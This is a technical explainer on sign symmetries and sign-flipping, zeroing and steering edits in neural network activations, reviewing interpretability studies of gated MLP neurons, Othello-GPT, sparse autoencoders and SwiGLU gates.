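A gated neuron's activation is $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g$ is the gate's pre-activation and $u$ is the linear branch's value. Negating both the row of $W_{up}$ that computes $u$ and the column of $W_{down}$ that multiplies the activation leaves the block's output unchanged. The gate has no such symmetry. Negating its row of $W_{gate}$ changes the activation by $-gu$, and no choice of signs for the other weights can undo this on every input. For example, when $g=3$ and $u=-2$, the activation changes from -5.7 to about 0.28.

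The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, but whether its gate is open is not. Gerstner and Schütze describe a "review" neuron, for example. Reversing the signs of its linear branch and its output together gives an equivalent neuron, whose positive activations mark evidence against "review" when the gate is open.

One can also flip the sign of a residual stream coordinate by negating every weight that writes to it, including those in the token embedding, and every weight that reads it. Whether this leaves the model's output exactly unchanged depends on the normalisation step before each block. RMSNorm divides the stream by the square root of its mean squared coordinate. Flipping a coordinate's sign doesn't change its square, so the divisor stays the same and the symmetry is exact.

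LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, and negating one of them changes this average. For example, the coordinates of the stream (4, 1, 1) average 2, so subtraction gives (2, -1, -1). If the first coordinate becomes -4, the average becomes -2/3, and subtraction gives about (-3.3, 1.7, 1.7) instead of the (-2, -1, -1) that the symmetry requires.

Moving the subtraction into the weights fixes this. Subtracting the average is a linear operation, so one can apply it in advance to every matrix and constant that writes to the stream. The stream then contains (2, -1, -1) from the start. Its average is zero, so RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm, and the coordinate can change sign as before.

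### What flipping the activation tests

Suppose a tanh unit is positive for plural subjects in one network and negative for them in its mirrored copy. Flipping only the activation's sign damages both networks equally. The damage therefore shows that the later weights depend on the sign convention set by the earlier weights, not that positive means plural.

Recorded activations show which sign a channel takes for plural subjects in a particular network, and the channel's outgoing weights show which outputs that sign favours. The activations and outgoing weights both change sign in the mirrored copy, so plural subjects favour the same outputs in both networks.

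Scaling a channel, setting it to zero, or replacing its magnitude with one constant for both signs has the same effect on a network and its mirrored copy, because negating the input to these edits just negates their output. This isn't true of zeroing negatives, taking the absolute value or adding an offset. For example, zeroing the negatives in one network corresponds to zeroing the positives in the other. For a tanh unit, a gated neuron or a residual coordinate, which side is negative is arbitrary, so an experimenter who zeroes the negative side should also zero the positive side.

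An exact control for the flip is to negate the channel and its outgoing weights together. The products $(-c)(-w)$ and $cw$ are equal, so the original output should return. For neuron `j` of a gated MLP, the hook from the first section goes on the linear branch:

```python
handle = mlp.up_proj.register_forward_hook(flip)
with torch.no_grad():
    mlp.down_proj.weight[:, j] *= -1
```

Computers negate numbers without rounding, so even a small difference in the output would point to a mistake, such as hooking the wrong module or missing another route by which the network reads the channel. If the output returns to its original value, then flipping the activation alone did damage because the activation no longer matched the weights that read it.

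This control also works on a ReLU unit's post-activation, because the only weights it changes are the outgoing ones. A symmetry of the network would also need new incoming weights that produce the negated activation, and a ReLU unit can't output a negative value.

In the residual stream, the control has to negate more weights. If the hook negates a coordinate after layer 10, later blocks still add contributions with the old sign. The experimenter must therefore negate every weight after layer 10 that writes to or reads from the coordinate, including those in the final output matrix.

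### Flipping along a direction

A model may represent a property along a direction that combines many coordinates, so flipping a single channel would miss most of it. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the component of an activation vector $h$ along $v$ is $v\cdot h$. Subtracting this component twice reverses it and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ alone:

$$h' = h-2(v\cdot h)v.$$

This operation is a reflection. If $v$ has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, the reflection is an ordinary channel flip. Two other common edits look similar. Projecting $v$ out subtracts the component along $v$ once, and steering adds or subtracts a fixed multiple of $v$ whatever that component is. The table shows all three, with $2v$ as the fixed vector for steering.

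| Edit | $h=(3,4)$, $v=(1,0)$ | $h=(3,4)$, $v=(0.6,0.8)$ | $h=(-3,4)$, $v=(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection: $h-2(v\cdot h)v$ | (-3, 4) | (-3, -4) | (3, 4) |
| Projection: $h-(v\cdot h)v$ | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Subtraction: $h-2v$ | (1, 4) | (1.8, 2.4) | (-5, 4) |

In the middle column, $v\cdot h=0.6\times3+0.8\times4=5$, which is the full length of $h$. Since $h$ lies entirely along $v$, the reflection reverses it and the projection reduces it to zero. In the last column, the component is already negative, so the reflection makes it positive, but the subtraction makes it more negative.

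Replacing $v$ with $-v$ leaves the reflection and the projection unchanged but turns the subtraction into an addition. Steering, unlike reflection, therefore requires choosing which end of the direction is positive. The reflection formula requires $v$ to have length 1. With $v=(2,0)$, it would turn (3, 4) into (-21, 4).

*ORBIT* (2026) compares steering and projection with a method by Vu and Nguyen that rotates $h$ towards or away from $v$ without changing the length of $h$. Adding a small vector approximates a small rotation when the length stays fixed, and projection corresponds to a target angle of 90 degrees. A reflection also fits this scheme because it changes the angle between $h$ and $v$ from $\theta$ to $180°-\theta$. In the first case in the table, the angle changes from about 53 to about 127 degrees and the length stays at 5.

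This assumes that zero lies between the two states. If the component is 5 when a property is present and 1 when it is absent, a flip gives -5 or -1, which the later layers may never have received. Reflecting around the midpoint $m=3$ instead, with $h-2(v\cdot h-m)v$, swaps the two values.

### AlterRep and relative clauses

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment that reversed directions in a language model, described in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. They tested BERT, a model that fills in masked words, on sentences like "The skater that the officers love [blank] happy." The correct verb is "is", because the blank is outside the relative clause "that the officers love". If the model treated the blank as part of the clause, the nearby plural "officers" would make "are" more likely.

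Their method, AlterRep, trains a series of linear classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The experimenters used eight classifiers, whose directions are at right angles to each other. To encode "inside", AlterRep makes every component along these directions positive, and to encode "outside" it makes them all negative. It also multiplies the components by $\alpha=4$, so a component $c$ becomes $4|c|$ or $-4|c|$. AlterRep therefore combines an absolute-value edit with scaling. A component with the wrong sign moves by $5|c|$, compared with $2|c|$ for a plain flip.

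Before the edit, BERT-base gave the wrong verb an average probability of 8%, counting only "is" and "are". Encoding "inside" at layer 7 of 12 raised this by 14 percentage points. Encoding "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars overlapped. Since there was little room for improvement, Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at the sentences in which the model had preferred the wrong verb. The error on those sentences fell by up to 16 points, but any disruptive edit might cause some of that drop by pushing the probability of a confident wrong answer towards 50%.

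The controls make it less likely that general disruption explains the main result. The edits had no significant effect on sentences without a relative clause, or on those where both nouns had the same number. Edits using ten random sets of eight directions produced only very small changes, which did not follow the predicted pattern. These sets had the same number of directions as the main edits, but may have moved the activations by a different amount. The clearest lesson is that only edits to the middle layers changed the verb as English grammar would predict, even though classifiers could detect the clause boundary at every layer.

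### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from earlier moves. They could recover the board from its activations with nonlinear probes but not with linear ones, which suggested that the model did not store the board as directions.

Linear probes for disc colour did poorly on Othello-GPT because of a sign convention. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Since the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and the component along the corresponding direction changes sign each time. For each colour, a linear probe therefore gets both signs about equally often. When Nanda trained separate colour probes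 on odd and even moves, their directions were nearly negations of each other. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reported that linear probes, at the best layer for each, classified squares correctly 75.0% of the time by colour and 99.6% of the time by owner.

Nanda then tested a true reversal. After layer 4, he negated the residual stream's component along the difference between the "mine" and "theirs" directions for one square. In the first example, the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. Other examples needed a larger multiple of the negated component, and one worked better at layer 3. The model also tended to give newly legal moves less probability than moves that had been legal before the edit. Nanda called these case studies the weakest part of his investigation. He suspected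 that using the component's absolute size would work better than scaling its existing value.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's systematic test uses addition instead of reflection. They changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. On 1,000 test positions, they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted wrong and missing moves. The model averaged 2.723 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it. Editing too few layers did not work, perhaps because the stream still carried information from earlier layers.

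These numbers are strong evidence that the two ends of the direction have opposite effects on the predicted moves. They are weaker evidence about the effect of exactly flipping the sign of an activation's component along that direction, because the added vector did not depend on the component's original value. A readable direction is not enough for either edit to work. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a one-layer model represented the board linearly and played legal moves about 95% of the time, but edits to that representation did not control its moves, although such edits did work in a four-layer model.

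### Features with two ends

More recent work examines whether language models generally use both ends of a direction. The usual tool for finding directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. Standard sparse autoencoders allow only zero or positive amounts of each feature, so they need two features pointing in opposite directions to represent both ends of an axis.

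*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) removed this restriction. A standard TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ values with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. With $k=2$, TopK keeps 4 and 1 from (4, -5, 1, 0.5), while AbsTopK keeps 4 and -5. In one example, a single AbsTopK feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

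Which word gets the positive sign is again arbitrary, because an AbsTopK autoencoder's output stays the same if we negate a feature's dictionary direction along with the weights and constant that compute the feature. The same symmetry holds for a tanh unit but not for a standard autoencoder.

Zhu and colleagues trained autoencoders on four language models and reported that AbsTopK usually reconstructed the activations more accurately than TopK. AbsTopK also did somewhat better at steering. Steering at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK. It lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK.

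*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) could not reproduce the gain in accuracy on real activations. AbsTopK cut the error by around 30 to 40% on synthetic data but did worse than TopK on both of the trained models tested, possibly because of differences in training. It did give the most stable dictionaries on both models, so signed features may be a more repeatable description of the activations. But neither accuracy nor stability shows that the model's later layers treat the two ends of a feature as opposites, and showing that requires editing the activations.

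### Steering with plus and minus the same vector

Researchers usually build a steering vector by taking the average activation on texts with some property and subtracting the average on texts without it. Adding the vector should promote the property, and subtracting it should suppress it. Running both edits at the same strength separates the part of the effect that reverses with the sign (the odd part) from the part that stays the same (the even part). The odd part is half the difference between the two scores. The even part accounts for any change in their average from the unedited score, which can happen, for example, when both edits disrupt the model.

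In some cases the two ends of a direction have opposite effects, as expected. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) steered the sentiment of Gemma-2-2B-IT with a difference vector and its reverse. The reversed vector had a win ratio of 0.72 on negative prompts and 0.21 on positive ones, and the original vector showed the opposite pattern. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), small amounts of steering sometimes raised the same model's MMLU score as a side effect. Some of these gains disappeared or became losses with the sign reversed. They would have remained if they came from a weak disturbance that helped regardless of direction.

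Opposite effects need not be equally strong. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) varied the strength of a vector for a "power" trait. The effect began to level off at about -0.6 on the negative side, but on the positive side it peaked at about 0.5 and then declined. The paper's method finds the usable range for each vector and rescales the two sides separately. Comparing the two signs at a single large strength could therefore make one side look inactive when it has gone past its useful range.

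Adding a steering vector can also have the opposite of the expected effect. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied vectors in the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Some vectors distinguished texts with a concept from texts without it very well, but adding them suppressed the concept and subtracting them promoted it. These inverted vectors appeared in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, across five concepts.

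The labelled texts determine which end of the vector counts as positive, but the weights that read the head's output determine what that end does, so moving toward the positive end need not strengthen the concept. For instance, a head might detect a concept and its output might then lead to that concept being reduced later, although Torop and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) similarly proves that, under its model of how concepts combine, the difference vector alone cannot determine the sign of the steering effect.

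Torop and colleagues developed a way to find a steering vector's correct sign without generating text. They steer one head and check whether later heads that detect the concept move towards it or away from it. If they move away, the vector is probably inverted and its sign should change. Inference-Time Intervention, an established method that steers many heads at once, uses the same sign for every chosen head, so inverted heads can counteract the others. Adding the sign check to this method improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

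### Flipping weights instead of activations

Sign flipping can also refer to a way of training weights. Ivan and Florian gave each weight in an image classifier a fixed random size and trained only its sign. They attached a trainable number $t$ to each weight and multiplied the weight by the sign of $t$. The sign function has zero slope almost everywhere, so they treated it as the identity function when computing gradients.

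| Network | Ordinary training | Signs only |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 97.96% | 98.14% |
| Conv2 | 69.41% | 68.94% |
| Conv4 | 76.04% | 75.54% |
| Conv6 | 79.68% | 79.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.45% | 87.85% |

LeNet classified handwritten digits, and the other networks classified small colour photographs. The percentages are the highest points of accuracy curves averaged over five runs. In four networks, training only the signs came within about half a percentage point of ordinary training, and in ResNet-18 it fell 2.6 points short. Training only the signs also worked when all the weights in a layer had the same magnitude.

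The experiment leaves the magnitudes of the activations intact, so it doesn't show that neural networks mostly use signs. A ReLU unit in one of these networks can still output 0.5 on one picture and 3 on another, and later layers can use the difference.

Weight flips also allow many more sign combinations than activation flips. LeNet's first hidden layer has 300 units and its second has 100, so 30,000 weights connect them. Training can set the sign of each weight separately, whereas the first hidden layer has only 300 activations to flip, and each flip reverses the signs of 100 weights together.

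## Zeroing the negative or the positive side in language models

In a ReLU network, zeroing a unit's negative pre-activations changes nothing, because ReLU already turns them into zero. GELU and SiLU units turn them into small negative values, no lower than about -0.17 for GELU and -0.28 for SiLU. Many interpretability researchers have assumed that these values don't matter. In a 2023 study that Gerstner and Schütze quote, Gurnee and colleagues described GELU as "essentially the same activation as a ReLU", though they also hoped that someone would find a mechanism that uses the negative values. Zeroing those values is an easy way to test the assumption.

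### Negative values in a ReLU network

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied the images that push a unit's pre-activation furthest below zero in InceptionV1, an image classifier that uses ReLU. In the first convolutional layer, these images resemble the ones that excite the unit most, but with the colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In late layers, the two sets of images seem unrelated. People could learn to predict one set from the other in the first layer but not in later ones.

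ReLU turns all these negative values into 0. Hamblin and colleagues argue that training still produces inhibition because negative weights keep a unit at 0 on images that would otherwise excite it. Suppose a duck's bill contributes +5 to a unit that detects bananas. If other features of the duck contribute -6, the total is -1 and the unit outputs 0. Without those features, it would output 5.

To find such images, they multiplied each activation in an earlier layer by the slope of the unit's response to that activation, then added up the positive and negative products separately. An image with two large sums excites and inhibits the unit at once. For a unit that detects curves, some of these images contained a curve at the right orientation in one place and one at an opposing orientation elsewhere. Large sums can be misleading, though. In toy networks with too few hidden units for their task,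 an input feature unrelated to an output still made positive and negative contributions to it, which mostly cancelled out.

For a ReLU unit, it matters whether the pre-activation is negative but not how negative it is. A SiLU unit could work the same way, with its small negative outputs as a harmless by-product.

### Wasserstein neurons

In a test presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Kong and colleagues edited only a small group of neurons, chosen by the shape of their pre-activation distributions. They recorded each neuron's pre-activations on the test set of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1, and computed their Wasserstein distance from a standard normal distribution. This distance is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. A neuron whose rescaled value was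 -1 half the time and +1 the other half would have a distance of about 0.54. Wasserstein neurons are those with the largest distances, typically the top 1% or so in each layer.

These neurons tend to give very different pre-activations for similar inputs. To measure this, Kong and colleagues picked random pairs of input vectors and divided the gap between the two pre-activations by the gap between the inputs, after scaling both. Ranking neurons by the average of this ratio gives much the same group as ranking them by the distance. In Llama 3.1 8B, 67% to 83% of the neurons in at least one of the two top-1% groups were in both, depending on the layer. Selecting neurons by the ratio also gave the same qualitative results.

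In GELU and SiLU models, most of the unusual structure in the neurons' distributions lies below zero, so Kong and colleagues expected the negative values of these neurons to matter. The distributions in OPT-1.3B, a ReLU model, also depart from the normal curve, but less of the structure is on the negative side.

### Zeroing the negative gate values

The edit replaces a pre-activation $a$ with $\max(a,0)$ just before the nonlinear function. The three main models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base, have gated blocks, so $a$ is the gate's pre-activation $g$. When $g$ is negative, the edit changes the neuron's activation from $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$ to 0, where $u$ is the output of the linear branch. This changes the activation by at most $0.28|u|$.

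These small edits doubled perplexity when applied to the top 2% of neurons in each layer of Llama and Mistral, and to the top 5% in Qwen. Applying them to equally many random neurons raised perplexity far less.

A model with doubled perplexity may do badly at everything, so Kong and colleagues ran a second control. They applied the edit to the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, adding neurons until perplexity matched that of the main edit. To match the top 1%, they needed roughly 35% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen, though they used 40% in Llama for the benchmarks.

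The table gives the percentage of correct answers. TSE is a set of about 350,000 sentence pairs that test agreement, reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items, which are words such as "any" and "ever" that are grammatical only in certain contexts. Random guessing scores 50%, as on BLiMP. The "other" rows are averages over eight multiple-choice benchmarks of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

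| Model and test | Unedited | Top 1% edited | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama, other | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral, other | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
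| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, other | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, editing 1% of neurons brought TSE accuracy close to chance, while the matched control slightly improved it. The control did much more damage on the other benchmarks. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, meaning that each edit harms an ability that the other leaves mostly intact. General damage to the model can't explain this pattern, because the control did more harm elsewhere without harming grammar.

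The size of the grammar effect depends heavily on the test. Llama lost 29 points on TSE but fewer than 4 on BLiMP, which covers a wider range of constructions. Qwen shows hardly any double dissociation. The main edit lowered its TSE score by 6.2 points and the control edit lowered it by 2.4, but on the other eight benchmarks the main edit did as much damage on average as the control, doing more on four and less on the other four. The Qwen scores support little more than the conclusion that the negative values of these neurons matter somewhat more for grammar than for other tasks.

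Several other results fit the grammar interpretation. In Llama, compared with the matched control, the main edit raised the loss most on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles, and not on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The early layers were the most sensitive, and editing only the first four raised the error on negative polarity items by 20%. Kong and colleagues also edited the same 5% of neurons in Pythia 1.4B at successive points in training. The edit harmed grammar more as the neurons' Wasserstein distances grew, while the harm from the two controls showed little or no such trend.

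The random neurons are an imperfect control. Rescaling each neuron's outputs to an average of 0 discards information about which were negative, so two neurons can have the same Wasserstein distance even if one is often negative and the other never is. Random neurons may therefore have fewer or smaller negative outputs for the edit to remove. Editing Wasserstein neurons does more damage, but this could be partly because the edit changes their outputs more.

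### Pairs of tokens below zero

Zeroing negative values removes the differences among them as well as their sign, and those differences seem to matter in these neurons. In Pythia 1.4B, Kong and colleagues took the neurons that separate similar inputs most strongly and sorted their most separated token pairs by the signs of the two pre-activations. In every layer except the first, both were negative in at least 30% of the pairs. Pairs with two positive values were rare. At the start of training, few pairs in layer 2 had two negative values, but the share rose quickly.

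GELU preserves such differences because its output is closer to zero for very negative inputs than for moderately negative ones. It turns -0.75 into -0.17 and -3 into -0.004. A neuron can therefore distinguish "for" from "the" even when both pre-activations are negative, because the later layers receive two different numbers.

Llama relies on this less. Most of its separated pairs have one positive and one negative value. But when Kong and colleagues edited Llama one layer at a time, its grammar worsened most after edits to the layers with the highest share of pairs in which both values were negative.

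Kong and colleagues concede that the edit itself could produce this correlation. Suppose a SiLU unit has pre-activations of -1 and -5 for two tokens. Its outputs are -0.269 and -0.033, and zeroing makes both 0, which removes the difference between them. For pre-activations of -1 and +1, the outputs differ by 1 before the edit and by 0.731 after it. Two positive values don't change. Zeroing the negatives will therefore harm negative pairs most, even if the model depends equally on all three kinds of pairs. For this reason, they base their main claims on the edits.

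They add that reversing the negative outputs, instead of removing them, partly answers this objection. Reversal keeps the two negative values distinct, at 0.269 and 0.033, but it can make mixed pairs indistinguishable. A pre-activation of about 0.44 also gives 0.269, so a token there looks the same as a token at -1. Edits that treat all three kinds of pair alike have yet to be tried.

### Four altered activation functions

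The reversal is one of four changes that Kong and colleagues made to SiLU in the Wasserstein neurons, each with a random control.

| Function used | Output at -1 | Output at 1 | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, unedited | -0.269 | 0.731 | |
| Negatives set to zero | 0 | 0.731 | large increase |
| ReLU on the positive side | -0.269 | 1 | very little change |
| Positives set to zero | -0.269 | 0 | larger increase than for zeroing negatives |
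| Negative outputs reversed | 0.269 | 0.731 | from 6.50 to 2,277 with the top 2% edited |

At 2% of neurons, reversing the sign did more damage than even removing every positive value. Kong and colleagues infer that the negative sign itself carries essential information, since the reversal changes each output's sign but not its size.

However, the reversal also moves each value twice as far as zeroing does, so under the quadratic rule for displacement it should raise the loss about four times as much. Zeroing the negatives of the top 2% doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, which raised the loss by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The rule therefore predicts a perplexity near 100 for the reversal. The reversal actually raised the loss by $\ln(2277/6.50)$, or 5.86, about 8.5 times as much as zeroing did.

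Under the quadratic rule, then, the reversal did roughly twice the damage that displacement alone would explain. But that rule was derived for small changes, and a loss increase of 5.86 is far too large to trust it. If damage grew with the cube of the displacement, the expected factor would be 8, close to the observed factor. Tripling the negative outputs would test the effect of sign more directly, because it moves them just as far as reversal does without changing their sign, but it isn't among the four edits.

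Two edits that are among the four make a useful comparison, because they add the same amount to the gate's output at mirrored inputs. For positive $x$,

$$x-\text{SiLU}(x)=x\,\sigma(-x)=-\text{SiLU}(-x).$$

Replacing SiLU with ReLU on the positive side raises the output at $x=1$ by 0.269, and zeroing the negative side raises the output at $x=-1$ by the same amount. The first change made almost no difference, but the second was very harmful. Part of the gap may arise because gates are negative more often than positive, so zeroing changes more values. Still, this comparison is better evidence than the reversal that small negative outputs matter in a way that equally small changes to positive outputs do not. It doesn't show whether the harm comes from losing the sign or from losing the differences among the negative values.

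Reversing the negative outputs does more damage than zeroing the positive ones. This difference would be telling if the reversal were the smaller edit. Positive outputs can be large, but which edit is smaller also depends on how often the gate is open. If gate pre-activations followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, zeroing the positives would produce nearly four times the mean squared displacement of the reversal. With a mean of -1, it would produce a quarter as much. The two edits therefore can't be ranked by size without the actual displacements in these neurons.

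The reversal changes the sign of only the negative gate outputs, though it is easy to mistake for a flip of the whole channel. The edited gate function is $|\text{SiLU}(g)|$, which the block then multiplies by the linear branch's value $u$. Since $u$ can have either sign, the resulting activations can too, as the table shows.

| $g$ | $u$ | Unedited | Negative gate outputs reversed | Whole channel flipped |
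|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 2 | -0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| -1 | -2 | 0.54 | -0.54 | -0.54 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.46 | 1.46 | -1.46 |
| 1 | -2 | -1.46 | -1.46 | 1.46 |

The edit reverses the neuron's contribution on tokens where the gate is closed and leaves it unchanged on the rest. It can turn a positive activation into a negative one, as in the second row. The edit directly tests the role of the sign of the gate's pre-activation, which has a fixed meaning, rather than the sign of the neuron's activation, which is arbitrary in a gated block.

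### What closed gates contribute

Gerstner and Schütze took a different approach to the negative side, comparing the weights within each neuron. A gated neuron has a gate vector and a linear input vector, which determine how it responds to the residual stream, and an output vector, which it adds to the stream. If the output vector points roughly the same way as the linear input vector, the neuron adds more of what it detects, which they call enrichment. They call it depletion when the two point in opposite directions and the neuron removes what it detects. Enrichment or depletion is conditional when the gate vector is at right angles to the other two, as in the "review" neuron. Two more classes cover neurons whose output vector aligns with only the gate vector or with neither input vector. Gerstner and Schütze count two vectors as aligned if their cosine is at least 0.5 in absolute value.

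They sorted the neurons of 12 models in this way. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons had an output aligned with one of their inputs, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In all the models, the middle of the distribution moved from enrichment in the early and middle layers towards depletion in the last few.

One depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has an output vector that points away from forms of the word "again", so a positive activation makes "again" less likely. Its activation is often strongly positive on punctuation where the next word turns out to be "meanwhile" or "instead". But on tokens such as "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate's pre-activation is slightly negative and the linear branch is positive. SiLU then gives a small negative gate value, so the activation is negative and makes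 "again" more likely. With ReLU, the gate value would be zero and the neuron would have no effect on these tokens.

Gerstner and Schütze derived this from weights and recorded activations, without intervening on the model. They picked neurons that looked easy to interpret, all near the end of the model, and left ablations to future work. Setting this neuron's negative gate values to zero on phrases ending in "once" would show whether the support for "again" affects the prediction.

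According to *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026), Gerstner and colleagues' later *Weakening Neurons* (2026) uses the same cosine to divide gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones. A strengthening neuron adds the direction it detects when its gate is open and, like the "review" neuron, subtracts a little of that direction when the gate is closed.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, added up this effect over whole layers. In ten gated models, 62% to 83% of gates were closed on a typical token, and 53% to 91% of the neurons in the layers they studied were strengthening ones. Each closed gate subtracts very little, but thousands of them together shrink whatever the MLP receives. When an earlier layer adds a vector to the residual stream, the next gated MLP removes 15% to 46% of it, averaged over directions.

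To get this result, Dam and Gopalakrishnan subtracted the previous layer's contribution from the input to an MLP, ran the MLP again, and measured how much less it wrote in the direction of that contribution when the contribution was present. They then divided this difference among groups of neurons. Closed strengthening neurons accounted for 71% to 140% of it, depending on the model. The share can exceed 100% because open strengthening neurons have the opposite effect.

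This shrinking also applies to vectors with no special relevance to the current token. In all ten models, the MLP removed at least as large a fraction of the vector that the same layer had written for a different token. Much of the negative side's effect may therefore be to shrink the residual stream in general, regardless of its content.

That suggests another reason why reversing negative outputs is so much worse than removing them. Kong and colleagues argue that reversal keeps the size of each output and so largely preserves the statistics that the normalisation steps use. This holds for a single neuron's output, but the residual stream is a sum, so its length depends on the signs of the outputs added to it. Suppose the stream has a component of 5 along some direction and closed neurons subtract 0.5, leaving 4.5. Zeroing their outputs leaves 5, and reversing them gives 5.5, an excess that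 can build up over many layers. We don't know whether the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons contribute enough to this subtraction for the effect to matter, because nobody has measured how many of them are strengthening neurons.

MLPs without gates also oppose their input, but through a different mechanism. Oh and colleagues trained GELU models and compared each neuron's output vector with the average direction to which the neuron responds. In a model with 405 million parameters, 83% of neurons had output vectors that opposed this direction. Flipping the output weights of these neurons, which is equivalent to flipping their activations, moved the model's predictions towards common tokens. This edit flips whole channels, and it shifts predictions in a recognisable direction instead of causing general damage.

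### Capping and removing the positive tail

Most of the signal in a SiLU network is on the positive side, where the output grows without limit. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* reports edits to this side in two small language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters. Each edit changed the gate function in every MLP block, but only for gate pre-activations above 0.88, the input at which SiLU outputs 0.62.

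Capping replaced every output above 0.62 with 0.62. Smooth attenuation made the output fall gradually towards zero as the pre-activation rose further. Hard removal set the output to zero immediately. The table gives the average increase in validation loss over three training runs and, in brackets, the factor by which perplexity increased.

| Edit | 9M parameters | 30M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capping | 0.032 (1.03) | 0.122 (1.13) |
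| Smooth attenuation | 0.093 (1.10) | 0.303 (1.35) |
| Hard removal | 0.403 (1.50) | 0.960 (2.61) |

The edits changed only the gate pre-activations that exceeded the threshold, which were 2.7% of the total in the smaller model and 5.0% in the larger one. But these produced 34% and 51% of the gate outputs' total squared size, so it is not surprising that removing them hurts performance.

Capping keeps a strongly open gate open and discards only how far open it was. In the smaller model, this raised perplexity by only 3%. Hard removal raised the loss about 13 times as much as capping did in that model, and about 8 times as much in the larger one. The size of the displacement explains this difference just as well as the idea that the network depends mainly on whether a gate is open and little on how far. At a pre-activation of 1.2, SiLU outputs 0.92. Capping moves this by 0.30 and removal by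 0.92, so the quadratic rule gives a ratio of 9.5. At a pre-activation of 3, the ratio would be only 1.6. The observed ratios are therefore what we would expect if the values that matter most lie not far above the threshold.

All three edits did more harm in the larger model, partly because more of its gate values lay above the threshold. Two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, aren't enough to extend the trend to a model such as Llama 3.1 8B.

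### What a trained network uses and what an architecture needs

The same study also trained models from scratch with a gate that has no open positive tail. This gate, MemGLU, is

$$\phi(g)=c_0\tanh(g)\,\text{sech}(g), \qquad \text{sech}(g)=\frac{2}{e^{g}+e^{-g}},$$

where $c_0$ is a constant that makes the gate's typical output at the start of training match SiLU's. Its output peaks at a pre-activation of 0.88 and then decays back to zero. Each MemGLU model had the same initial weights and saw the same data in the same order as a SwiGLU model.

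The final losses were almost equal. At 9 million parameters, MemGLU reached 5.720 and SwiGLU 5.727, and at 30 million, MemGLU reached 3.558 and SwiGLU 3.554. MemGLU's loss was lower in all three paired runs at the smaller size and higher in all three at the larger. Removing the tail from a trained SwiGLU model raised the loss by up to 0.96, whereas a model trained without the tail from the start finished within 0.01 of one trained with it.

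These results are compatible because a trained SwiGLU network uses the tail, but the architecture doesn't need it. The MemGLU networks were organised differently. In the 30-million-parameter models, pre-activations above 0.88 contributed 51% of the squared gate output with SwiGLU and 8% with MemGLU.

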